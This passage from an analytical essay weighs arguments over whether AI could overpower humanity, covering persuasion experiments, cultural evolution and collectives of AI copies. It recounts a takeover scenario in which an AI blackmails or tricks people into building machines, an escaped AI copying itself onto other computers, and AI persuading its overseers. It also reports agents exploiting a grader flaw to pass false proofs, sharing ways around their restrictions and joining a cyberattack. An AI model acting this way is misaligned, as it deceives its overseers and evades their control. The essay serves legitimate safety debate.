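Concluding from this history that AI will not overpower humanity requires assuming that tools add to the power of whoever holds them and that people will keep control of AI. The first assumption is easy to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the second as both a forecast and advice, describing AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of" and saying that this does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A LessWrong contributor disputed this in *AI is not normal technology*. They agreed that benchmarks often overstate how useful AI is and that adoption is slow where safety is at stake, but thought that AI might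 change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology had.

### The predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If AI were much better than people at either task, it might gain power without owning factories. They consider chess unusual because human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better. In many other areas, they argue, chance accounts for much of the outcome, and trained people already come close to the best that anyone could do.

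The forecasting prediction looked safe when it was made. A 2025 article was titled *Why humans are still much better than AI at forecasting the future*. A year later, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described people who had modified ordinary AI models for forecasting and claimed to be beating prediction markets by wide margins. One also claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The blogger believed them, but allowed that the stock market result could be luck. The people making these claims have a product or a fund to promote, and trading profits are an indirect measure of skill at predicting elections. Their claims make the prediction doubtful, but refuting it would take a controlled comparison with trained teams.

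Even a small gain in accuracy could be worth a lot. Another post on the blog, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, explains that sport is hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep the teams equal, since nobody would watch a game whose winner was obvious. A forecaster who is only slightly better than the rest can still win a great deal of money by betting there. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that humans are near the limit of accuracy, AI could still profit from the small remaining margin.

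The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom rated a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI beat them by a further 4.6 points, and it beat professional fundraisers by 5.9. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

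Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people could catch up with the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then used 54% more checkable claims, but they were not significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the AI seems to have had no special skill at argument, and the best humans may well be near the limit of what one can do in fifty words. But people can't write 300 words in a second, so the result also shows that their general claim about persuasion was too strong.

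Their narrower prediction, about getting people to act against their own interests, remains largely untested. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. Donating is a real act, but this one cost at most a pound, and many donors would be glad to have done it. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

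Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to defend the framework. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they addressed common misunderstandings and announced a book on the subject. No title in *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays up to August 2026, indicates a change of mind about forecasting or persuasion. The June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* makes a stronger claim in its title than the August essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which rests on two case studies and leaves open the possibility that agents will be able to do such research later.

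### Whether people will go on holding the tools

Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can use tools as a person would once it is given a goal, a bank account and access to other software. If such a system pursued aims of its own, every tool within its reach would add to its power instead of its owner's. The distinction between capability and power doesn't rule this out, because even if power depends on tools, an AI could be the one that has them.

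People can also gain the use of a society's tools without having made them. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, remarks that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He offers this as a reason to distinguish intelligence from power, which helps Narayanan and Kapoor. But Stalin's career is a problem for the cultural objection, because he controlled Soviet society's institutions and so did not have to out-invent or out-produce it. An AI might likewise try to take over institutions instead of competing with them, though Stalin needed years and a great many human followers.

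Narayanan and Kapoor rely on building control into AI systems through ordinary security principles, such as giving a system only the access it needs, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They don't want a person to approve every action because, they write, in most cases this either turns the person into a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. The persuasion experiments show why it would lose. The AI's whole advantage vanished at human speed, so a campaign that checked each message before sending it would give up most of the benefit of using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many ways to supervise a system between checking everything and checking nothing, and businesses do manage employees whose letters nobody reads. Whether such supervision would hold against a system that was trying to escape it is a harder question, and the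 comparison with past technologies can't answer it, because no earlier tool tried to escape supervision.

An AI might not need to act for itself. The EA Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI oracles. According to the post, such systems would come close to human-level general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the word "normal". An executive who follows an oracle's advice still has legal control of it, but she has practical control only as long as she can tell good advice from bad. Participants in the persuasion experiments were poor at this. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that they had been lied to. Executives should do better because they have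 staff, records and more time than the participants' fourteen minutes, but nobody knows how much better.

Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive AI to add to the power of whoever deploys it, or of the companies that build it and decide which positions it will argue for. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict the same. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a system with the wrong aims could use its persuasive skill on its overseers. To take over this way, one AI would have to win over those overseers and also keep ahead of the AIs that other people, or other AIs, were using.

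## The reply that the capacity for culture is a feature of minds

Even if human power lies in tools and institutions, something has to explain why humans have them and chimpanzees do not. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3*, a web page on machines and culture, attributes humans' dominance to "their ability to create and transmit adaptive cultural innovations" rather than to individual intelligence. Many objectors would put it the same way. Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison reply that the capacity for culture is an ability of human minds, that chimpanzees have little of it, and that a better mind might have more.

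### The reply in its holders' words

Bostrom opens the chapter of *Superintelligence* on "cognitive superpowers" by arguing that humans dominate the Earth mainly because their brains have "a slightly expanded set of faculties compared with other animals". In his account, greater intelligence let humans transmit culture more efficiently, and they have now accumulated enough knowledge for space flight, hydrogen bombs and factory farms. He infers that anything much more intelligent than humans would probably be extremely powerful, because it could accumulate knowledge much faster and invent new technologies sooner. He does not suggest that such a mind could do without accumulated knowledge.

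Bostrom had gone further in a short 2009 essay, writing that every invention and theory has "gone through the birth canal of the human intellect" and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because better instruments or more ordinary brains might speed up development more than better brains would. Growth accelerated after farming began, when the number of brains rose but their design hardly changed.

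The first chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, "Humanity's Special Power", covers what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical limit to how smart anything can get, according to its online supplement. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of the book, quotes its list of the human abilities that a superintelligence would surpass: thinking, generalising from experience, solving scientific puzzles, inventing technologies, planning, and reflecting on and improving oneself. The list does not include learning from other people as a separate item, and on a view like theirs it need not, because someone who generalises well learns more from a book or a lesson, just as she does from an experiment.

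### Why science needs both communication and able minds

Yudkowsky (2013) gives the most careful version of the reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He begins with a difficulty for his own side. Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but humans are also far more numerous and communicate far better. The more of the achievement we attribute to numbers or writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. He compares this to a portfolio of shares and bonds that returned 20% last year, where the better the shares did, the worse the bonds must have done.

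Yudkowsky then gives the natural objection to dividing the credit this way. If brain-computer interfaces could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would have a better way of passing on what they know than humans have ever had. But "they'd probably still never understand linear algebra, even in a million years". Perfect communication does not help a group with an idea that none of its members can form. Science needs both communication and individual ability, which Yudkowsky calls a joint causal dependency. He adds that individual ability is not enough either, since the discovery and use of electricity is not a feature of any single brain.

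The case is imaginary, but few objectors would dispute the result, and Levy says himself that intelligence is necessary. What the result implies for machines depends on how the two factors combine. Let *A* stand for the ability of individual minds, *C* for the quality of communication between them, and *K* for the rate at which they accumulate knowledge. One possibility is

*K* = *A* × *C*,

and another is

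*K* = min(*A*, *C*),

in which the scarcer factor sets the rate. As far as linear algebra is concerned, the chimpanzees' *A* is zero, so both formulas give zero however good their communication becomes. For humans the formulas differ. Under the product, doubling *A* doubles the rate. Under the minimum, if communication is what holds people back, doubling *A* does nothing. The chimpanzees therefore can't show whether a mind abler than a human's would accumulate knowledge faster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky need something closer to the product.

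Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting it. He thinks no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output, and he guesses that on many problems, researchers with brains four times as large would achieve much more than four times as many ordinary researchers. He admits this involves "considerable handwaving".

Yudkowsky's argument from the fossil record is better. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed the same thinking for 19%, and further thinking were of little use, natural selection should have favoured smaller brains. Brains instead became both better organised and much larger, much as people sometimes spend more on lighting when it becomes cheaper. The benefits of extra thinking must therefore have outweighed the energy it used through most of human evolution. But the benefit here is surviving offspring, which is different from accumulated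 knowledge, and the argument may not extend to recent times. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and infers that there has been no strong recent selection for size.

### Three claims about culture and intelligence

People who say that culture rests on intelligence may mean any of three things:

1. Necessity: a mind needs some level of cognition to have cumulative culture at all.
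2. Increase: above that level, more cognition gives more culture.
3. Self-sufficiency: one sufficiently able mind could match a civilisation's accumulated knowledge by itself.

Almost everybody accepts that culture requires some level of intelligence, as the chimpanzees with copied skills illustrate. This doesn't support the case for takeover. A driver has to be tall enough to see over the steering wheel, but extra height doesn't make her a better driver, and in the same way intelligence beyond the required level may not add to the capacity for culture.

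Objectors most often attack the claim that an AI could be self-sufficient. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams argues that nobody could design even a kayak from scratch, let alone a jetpack. He is surely right about people. The best evidence that a machine might be different is still AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, but that evidence is limited to a game.

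But the AI in the takeover scenarios doesn't have to be self-sufficient. Yudkowsky has his AI start "from the then-existing human technological base". Bostrom retells another scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins and emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. It then pays, blackmails or tricks somebody to get them to mix the contents of the vials that arrive by courier, and the mixture assembles itself into a primitive machine that can build better ones. The AI contributes the protein design, and human culture supplies everything else, including the laboratories and the courier. An AI trained on much of what people have written would also start with more human knowledge than any person could learn, so it would only have to add to that knowledge faster than others do, not rediscover it.

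The takeover conclusion needs a strong form of the claim of increase, in which the gain from extra cognition is steep enough, and continues far enough beyond the human range, for one system to advance faster than the rest of the world. The rest of the world has the same written record and, as Kraus points out, might have billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence appeared. When Bostrom remarks that intelligence makes transmission more efficient, he doesn't say by how much.

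Bostrom relies on the fact that a fairly small growth in the brain gave humans a spectacular gain in power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis answered that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a human as a human compares to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's, but elephants do not have mice at their mercy the way humans do.

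*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, says that Bostrom's claims were weaker than Davis had reported and that Bostrom never said intelligence could bring omnipotence. The correction is fair, but Davis's elephant example also counts against the weaker claim. A better answer is that elephants and mice both fall below the level at which knowledge begins to accumulate, so extra cognition has no culture to add to. Davis's example shows that power doesn't rise smoothly with brains. Neither it nor the chimpanzee example can show what happens above the human level, because no species has ever been there. Some objectors suspect that humans have already had most of the gain, a possibility Yudkowsky considers at length.

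### What more of the capacity would consist of

A machine with "more of the capacity for culture" might, for example, learn faster from records, remember more, or be better at passing on knowledge accurately, recombining ideas, understanding causes or teaching. Some of these abilities would mainly benefit a group of people, and others a single mind.

Faster learning from records would help a single mind more than a society. A society already divides its libraries among specialists, so faster reading would mainly shorten their education. A single mind that read fast enough could know everything a university's staff know between them. Faster thinking would also help it in a way that adding people can't, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky calculates that 150,000 years of nonstop conversation, at one statement every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² statements. A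 2013 computer processor could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day, but a step is much smaller than a statement, so the comparison overstates the processor's advantage.

Davis objects that speed only saves time, since a slow machine can do whatever a machine ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long. Saving time is a large advantage in a race, but a smaller one when the next step is an experiment that takes a year.

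Fidelity matters much more to a group, which must pass on its knowledge every generation. If each generation passes on a fraction *f* of its knowledge, *f*ⁿ of the original survives after *n* generations. With *f* at 0.99, about 37% remains after a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years. With *f* at 0.95, only about 0.6% remains. Real groups do better than this because many pupils learn from many teachers, and one pupil may learn what another misses. A mind that does not die learns something once and keeps it, so it avoids nearly all of these losses.

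Even a single transfer can go wrong, however, when nobody has written the technique down. In 1861, members of an expedition to cross Australia ate cakes that Aboriginal people had made for them from the seeds of the nardoo plant. They refused further help and made their own, grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water as they had seen others do, but they had missed the first step, which was roasting. According to Levy, the cakes satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths. An AI that learned from written descriptions would run the same risk with any step the writers had left out.

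Better memory would help both a group and a single mind. A group can lose a craft when the last person who knows it dies without a pupil, and better memories would make such losses rarer. A single mind has nobody else to ask, so everything it uses must be in its own memory or in a record it can search. But the capacity for culture can't consist only of memory. The philosopher Magnus Vinding writes in *Consciousness* that chimpanzees have better working memory (the ability to hold things in mind while using them) than humans, and that they beat people at some video games, including ones that involve navigating complex mazes.

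Recombination means joining ideas from separate fields into something new. Groups do this by living close together and talking. In the first chapter of his book, Bostrom writes that after the adoption of agriculture, more people meant more ideas, and denser populations let ideas spread more easily and some individuals specialise. A single mind that knew every field could combine ideas held by people who have never met. But it might be worse at rejecting its own bad combinations. Levy argues that scientists look hard for evidence against one another's theories but are lax about their own, so a community of biased people can find the truth better than its members would separately. Whether copies of one AI could criticise each other in this way depends on how different they are.

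Understanding why a technique works seems less important to human groups than one might expect. Levy describes a 1993 experiment in which people showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake held tines down, so that many sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat edge, while the children tended to copy what they had seen. Levy also points out that it takes little intelligence to notice that one bow shoots better than another, and that people keep food taboos that protect their health without being able to explain them. Blind copying can work for a group because many people over many generations try small variations and keep the good ones. One mind working alone doesn't have all those people trying variations, so it has far more to gain from seeing in advance which ones will work.

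Teaching is useful to a mind only if it has others to teach. It would greatly help a human group, and an AI could use it to bring its copies or human allies up to its level. The chimpanzees in Yudkowsky's example could teach perfectly but had nothing difficult to teach.

### Whether the capacity is intelligence at all

Some of these components have little to do with solving problems. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, another session of Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, asked why humans' better transmission of culture should be attributed to general intelligence and not to specific improvements in storing and communicating information. If better transmission made humans powerful, then even better transmission should bring more power, for instance through better languages, more storage or quicker retrieval of relevant facts. The commenter granted that AI may well have these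 things. But people can have many of them too, since anyone who can read can use a better library.

Vinding puts even less weight on intelligence. In his summary of research on human uniqueness, individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate closely with members of their own group. The last two are inclinations as much as abilities, since an animal might be able to copy its neighbour but have no inclination to. If chimpanzees lack culture because they lack these inclinations, a machine could be very good at solving problems and still be poor at building on what others know.

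In the 2009 essay, Bostrom used "intelligence" for the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom, so a talent for learning from others would count as intelligence too. This answers the objection only by definition. A machine that excels at mathematics and programming is not yet superintelligent in this sense, and defenders have to show that it would acquire the social abilities as well. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could develop whatever skills it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. He may be right, but this argument depends on self-improvement, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't support it.

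Language models provide a stronger answer to the suggestion that the capacity for culture is a matter of motivation. They have no inclination to imitate anyone before training, but their builders use training to make them absorb human writing, whereas evolution had to give children a disposition to watch and copy. Cooperation might also come easily, since the parts of an AI need not have conflicting interests. This is a problem for defenders of takeover by a single AI, because a capacity acquired this way owes nothing to superior problem-solving, and a rival's AI that went through similar training would have it too.

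### Whom a better learner would learn from

In 1846, sea ice trapped two British ships at King William Island in the Arctic, which the local Netsilik Inuit regard as rich in resources. The crews had prepared well and their leader, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic trip, but every member of the expedition died. A little over fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. Levy uses the two expeditions to show the limits of human ingenuity. Franklin's men presumably had the ability to learn the same skills but lacked teachers.

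An AI would learn from the written record, but that record leaves out much of what skilled people do, and it goes out of date. Levy argues that in a rapidly changing world, access to human culture as it stood at any one time would not be enough, and an AI would have to keep taking part in its development. He thinks greater intelligence and a copy of the existing record would give machines mastery only if they could stop the world from changing, which he considers highly unlikely.

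This seems to get the effect of rapid change backwards. Levy cites the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who hold that imitation is most useful where conditions change neither too quickly nor too slowly. Levy adds that innovation beats imitation when conditions change very quickly. Rapid change should then favour a mind that can work things out for itself. He expects the internet to let people copy one another's innovations fast enough to keep up, but the AI would have the internet too.

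Depending on others also restrains a learner less than it might appear to. An AI that relies on human researchers for new findings can read what they publish without asking them for anything. It would lose that source only after a takeover, if it had ended their work. Until then, humans would also learn from the AI. Levy expects innovations by AIs to reach humans even if the AIs are unfriendly, because the historical and archaeological record contains many cases of groups adopting a rival's innovations. To pull ahead, a single AI would have to keep learning from everyone else while letting them learn very little from it.

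## The reply that many copies of an AI would have a culture of their own

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue from what one very capable mind could do. Other writers accept most of the cultural account of human success but still expect AI to be dangerous, because software is easy to copy. If a mind needs a society to become powerful, an AI could create one from copies of itself.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, described the rise of humans from the perspective of chimpanzees. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but cultural evolution made millions of humans much more intelligent as a group. Ngo expects something similar from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. He expects that whoever trains an AGI will want to run many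 copies to get more work done, and will want the copies to share what they find. He calls such a group of copies a collective AGI.

Proponents of this reply accept the objector's claim that an AI would have to compete with humanity as a whole. They dispute only the assumption that the AI would compete as one mind.

### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued from the number of AI copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that is no smarter than people and can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the same computers can run many copies afterward.

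Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with biological brains and evolution. He chose values that suit an early arrival, around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that went into training would therefore keep one copy running for

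10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it would run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies would also work around the clock. At 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would put in the hours of about 1.3 billion full-time workers.

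The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure, the same training run would yield only 30 million copies. He adds that using all of her central assumptions would give more copies than his own do, presumably because hers also imply a larger training run.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar order of magnitude for a much earlier date in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, based on the clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million of them could therefore do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although Amodei allows that the physical world might respond too slowly to keep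 them busy. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* also thought that if powerful AI arrived early, there would be only millions of instances, or tens of millions at best.

Three hundred million copies would be slightly fewer than the population of the United States, which does not completely dominate the rest of the world. Karnofsky treats the number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions. But this argument relies on growth, which raises Hanson's question of why one project should grow so much faster than the others. The chimpanzee comparison also exaggerates how far ahead the copies would be at first. Chimpanzees had no governments or written records when humans began to spread, whereas the copies would face billions of people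 who have both.

### What copies could share

Ngo's report *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) names three things he expects to matter between human-level AI and superintelligence: replication (making copies), cultural learning (copies learning from one another), and recursive improvement (AIs doing AI research). The first two correspond to different parts of human culture, and copying helps those parts to different degrees.

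Teaching a person a trade takes years, and the pupil rarely ends up with everything the teacher knew. A copy of a trained AI has all of the original's skills from the start, because those skills are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. This removes most of the work of educating each new member of a society.

New discoveries are harder to share. When a language model works something out during a job, the result is at first only text in its own working record. Other copies can learn it by reading that text, and the next version can learn it if the developer uses the text in training. Copies would pass on discoveries much as people do, by writing them down, although they read faster. Ngo thinks AIs could also share information in other ways, because language carries far less than thought does and they could send each other data at any rate their builders allowed.

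*Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, another writer's summary of Ngo's report, summarizes the argument about cultural learning as the claim that superintelligent AIs would also be "super-coordinators", and acknowledges that this is vague. This claim is the weakest step in the argument, because clever people often cooperate badly, and working well on a committee takes different skills from doing good mathematics.

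Ngo thinks a group of AIs would be less efficient than one AI of the same total size, since training shapes all the parts of a single system to work together. For the same reason, he expects that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But a group can change how it works more easily than a brain can, because the parts of a single mind fit together rigidly. A group can adopt a better way to run a debate, for example, and a collective AGI could likewise redesign its own institutions.

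In Daniel Filan's 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo asked listeners to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking 1,000 times faster, with computers sped up to match. They would do five centuries of work in six months. He conceded that they would find it harder to deal with the outside world, which matters a great deal if progress depends on experiments. The example also takes culture for granted, since Ngo's scientists, like AIs trained on human writing, would start with what people have learned since the Stone Age.

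### Kasparov against the World

Whether a large population is much more capable than its best member depends on the task and on how well the members combine their work. Yudkowsky's main example of people combining their work badly is the 1999 online chess game between Kasparov and "the World", which he cited against Chollet. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

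The World lost to one exceptional player, Kasparov, despite having thousands of times as much brain. But the game was closer than this suggests, since Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into one. The World evidently played far better than its average voter could have.

A simple model helps explain why. To play a strong move, the World needed somebody to find it and enough voters to recognise it. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 5,000 randomly chosen players will on average be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50,000 about 4.2. Having ten times as many players therefore makes the best one only about half a standard deviation stronger. The others can read the best player's recommendation, but they can't acquire the judgement behind it. If they find the move strange, they may vote for something else.

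Copying would remove this limit. Five thousand copies of Kasparov would all have Kasparov's judgement, so the game is little evidence of how well they would play. But 5,000 identical votes are no better than one, so the copies would need another way to use their numbers. Each might analyse a different continuation. If every position offers three moves worth considering, the number of continuations triples with each move by either side, and 5,000 copies can look less than eight moves further ahead, or four by each player. That would help, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of copies.

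Chess suits large groups poorly because everyone has to agree on each move before the game can continue. Science includes some tasks like this and others that are easier to divide. Copies that test thousands of chemical compounds on a computer, or write separate parts of a large program, may get work done nearly in proportion to their number.

The game fits awkwardly with Karnofsky's argument. If thousands of people could not match one champion, a better mind may matter more than a larger population, as Yudkowsky believes. The copies in Karnofsky's argument are no more capable than people, so the argument depends on their number. He can answer that humanity also has trouble combining its members' efforts, and that copies with identical skills would have less trouble.

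### Experiments with groups of agents

To test whether AIs can build up a culture, researchers would have to run many generations of them, let each generation start with what the previous one left, and measure whether later generations could do things that a single AI could not. Google DeepMind tested a smaller part of this in an experiment on how a discovery spreads among copies within one session. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the experiment in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*).

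The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, ranging from easy exercises to unsolved conjectures. An agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, and these all ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had a public bulletin board and could send one another private messages. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a solution, the solution was added to a library that all the agents could read, and the problem was removed from the pool. The instructions forbade cheating.

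In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass false proofs. The trick spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

Sharing quickly spread techniques from one agent to the rest of the group. But the library kept whatever the grader accepted, so it filled with worthless proofs once the grader failed. A hunter soon notices a bad bow, but a bad theory can survive for generations if nobody can check it. A population of AIs would accumulate errors as quickly as knowledge unless it had a reliable way to tell them apart.

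Clark reports no comparison with agents that worked alone, so it is unclear whether sharing helped the agents find the 37 genuine solutions. The experiment also lasted less than an hour and a half. Longer-term accumulation would require later agents to build on earlier results instead of just reusing them.

Agents have also shared results where nobody had set up a library for them. Clark reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts from June 2026 on a German wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had asked one another for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around their restrictions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Both cases suggest that agents can cooperate on a large scale without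 human direction. But the agents were cooperating on tasks they already had, and it is unclear from either case whether they would go on improving a body of knowledge once the task was over.

Another possible failure is that copies converge on the same ideas. They have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and this limits what they gain by comparing answers. Suppose that *N* copies each estimate some quantity, and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is *ρ*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

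*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 copies are worth about nine independent estimators. A million copies are worth ten. The formula applies to pooled judgements, and copies that divide up a job can still get more done. But a society of copies could be very productive while it remained blind to an error that every member shared, and a human society of the same size would have more varied critics.

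Differences in experience might restore some of the variety. *Position*, a 2024 paper that calls for research on "societies" of interacting language models, used a small community of models to illustrate how their outputs could become more diverse as they interacted. This small example doesn't establish that millions of copies would do the same. The DeepMind agents responded differently to the cheating, but the cheating narrowed the range of methods, because an agent that spent time on a genuine proof usually lost the problem to one that used the trick.

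### Whether a population of copies is one AI

If copies count as a single AI only while they act to the same end, then whether 300 million copies are one AI depends on their aims. A commenter on *AGIs as collectives* doubted that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and many, but suggested two tests. The first is whether the programs have different final goals, so that they would treat one another as opponents or bargaining partners. The second is whether two groups of computers would both go on pursuing their goals if every cable between them were cut. Two copies with the same goal are one AI by the first test and two by the second. For takeover, the first test matters more, since copies that share a goal would combine whatever they gained. The second test matters to anyone trying to stop them, because shutting down one group would leave the other running.

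Ngo expects copies to inherit the aims of the original. He told Filan that if the first system is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its makers want, a collection of its copies will be too, and that if it isn't, they won't be. The DeepMind experiment complicates this. The agents had the same weights and instructions, but of the 38 that learned of the trick, 14 broke the rule by using it, five of them after hesitating, while 24 refused and protested. The other 62 never learned of it. Copies with the same disposition may still act differently when they have seen different things.

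Some of the 24 objectors filed bug reports and proposed repairs, and one said it would stop work until the organisers restored integrity. But nobody was reading the reports as they came in, and the agents could not remove false proofs or punish the cheats, so 14 cheats were enough to ruin the result. Ngo's expectation that a group of AIs could redesign its own institutions depends on its members having the power to change the rules, which these agents lacked. The cultural objector could fairly say that AIs need institutions as much as people do.

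If the copies' aims differed more seriously, they would lose part of the advantage Bostrom sees in an AI over a company, whose employees have preferences of their own. Ngo thinks that, for this reason, a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AI of equal intelligence. He is not wholly reassured, because competition within the group could push it towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. A group's aims might also be harder to correct by further training, since it is hard to tell which members deserve credit or blame for what the group did.

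Rivals can make copies too. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that contrasts a world under one dominant AI with a world of several, describes the first as the outcome of a race for a decisive strategic advantage. The ability to copy an AI does not by itself produce that advantage. If two projects have similar systems, the number of copies each can run depends mainly on its hardware, so a project with a fifth of the world's AI hardware could run about a fifth of the copies. In Hanson's parity calculation, copying raises the growth rates of the project and its rivals alike. The largest population of copies could still pull ahead if its members shared their discoveries with one another and none leaked to rivals.

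Karnofsky considers the objection that a balance of power between companies and governments would protect everyone. He answers that the balance would not help if AIs with different owners were willing to coordinate against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This is a reason to fear AIs in general, but it does little to support the claim that one AI would take over. It also assumes more cooperation than 100 copies of a single model achieved in DeepMind's experiment.

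He comes closer to the claim about one AI when he supposes that people cautiously run human-level AI on only a small part of the world's computers. A single system that escaped control could then copy itself onto the rest with little competition. If many rival AIs were already using those computers, an escaped system would find it harder to multiply but would have far more AIs to recruit.

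## Whether the gain from culture can be had only once

More copies, better memory and faster reading would all help an AI accumulate knowledge, but they may not help it as much as culture helped humans. The large gain may have come from becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all, which can happen only once. An AI that accumulated knowledge better would then only be improving on something people already do. Objectors who take this view can accept that culture rests on the human mind and still deny that a better mind would bring a second gain of the same size.

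### From nothing to something

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), calls the chimpanzee comparison a false analogy for this reason. He identifies two abilities that modern humans have and chimpanzees lack entirely. Humans can state and develop complex ideas in a symbolic language, and they build on the tools of their ancestors. Some animals use sticks and stones, and a few shape them, but Vinding thinks only humans improve what earlier generations made.

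He doubts that later progress could match steps this large. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superior mind could only refine the predictions. Biologists have worked out the core of how life evolved, a discovery that can be made only once. Chimpanzees get energy only by eating, whereas humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A machine might harvest more, but people are already increasing the amount without a new species.

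Vinding also infers that people could understand a superintelligence much better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who considers a computer made from an entire solar system and points out that physics already sets limits on how much it could compute. This is a fair answer to the claim that such a machine would be incomprehensible. It is less reassuring about the machine's power, since a chess player can understand how a chess program works and still lose to it.

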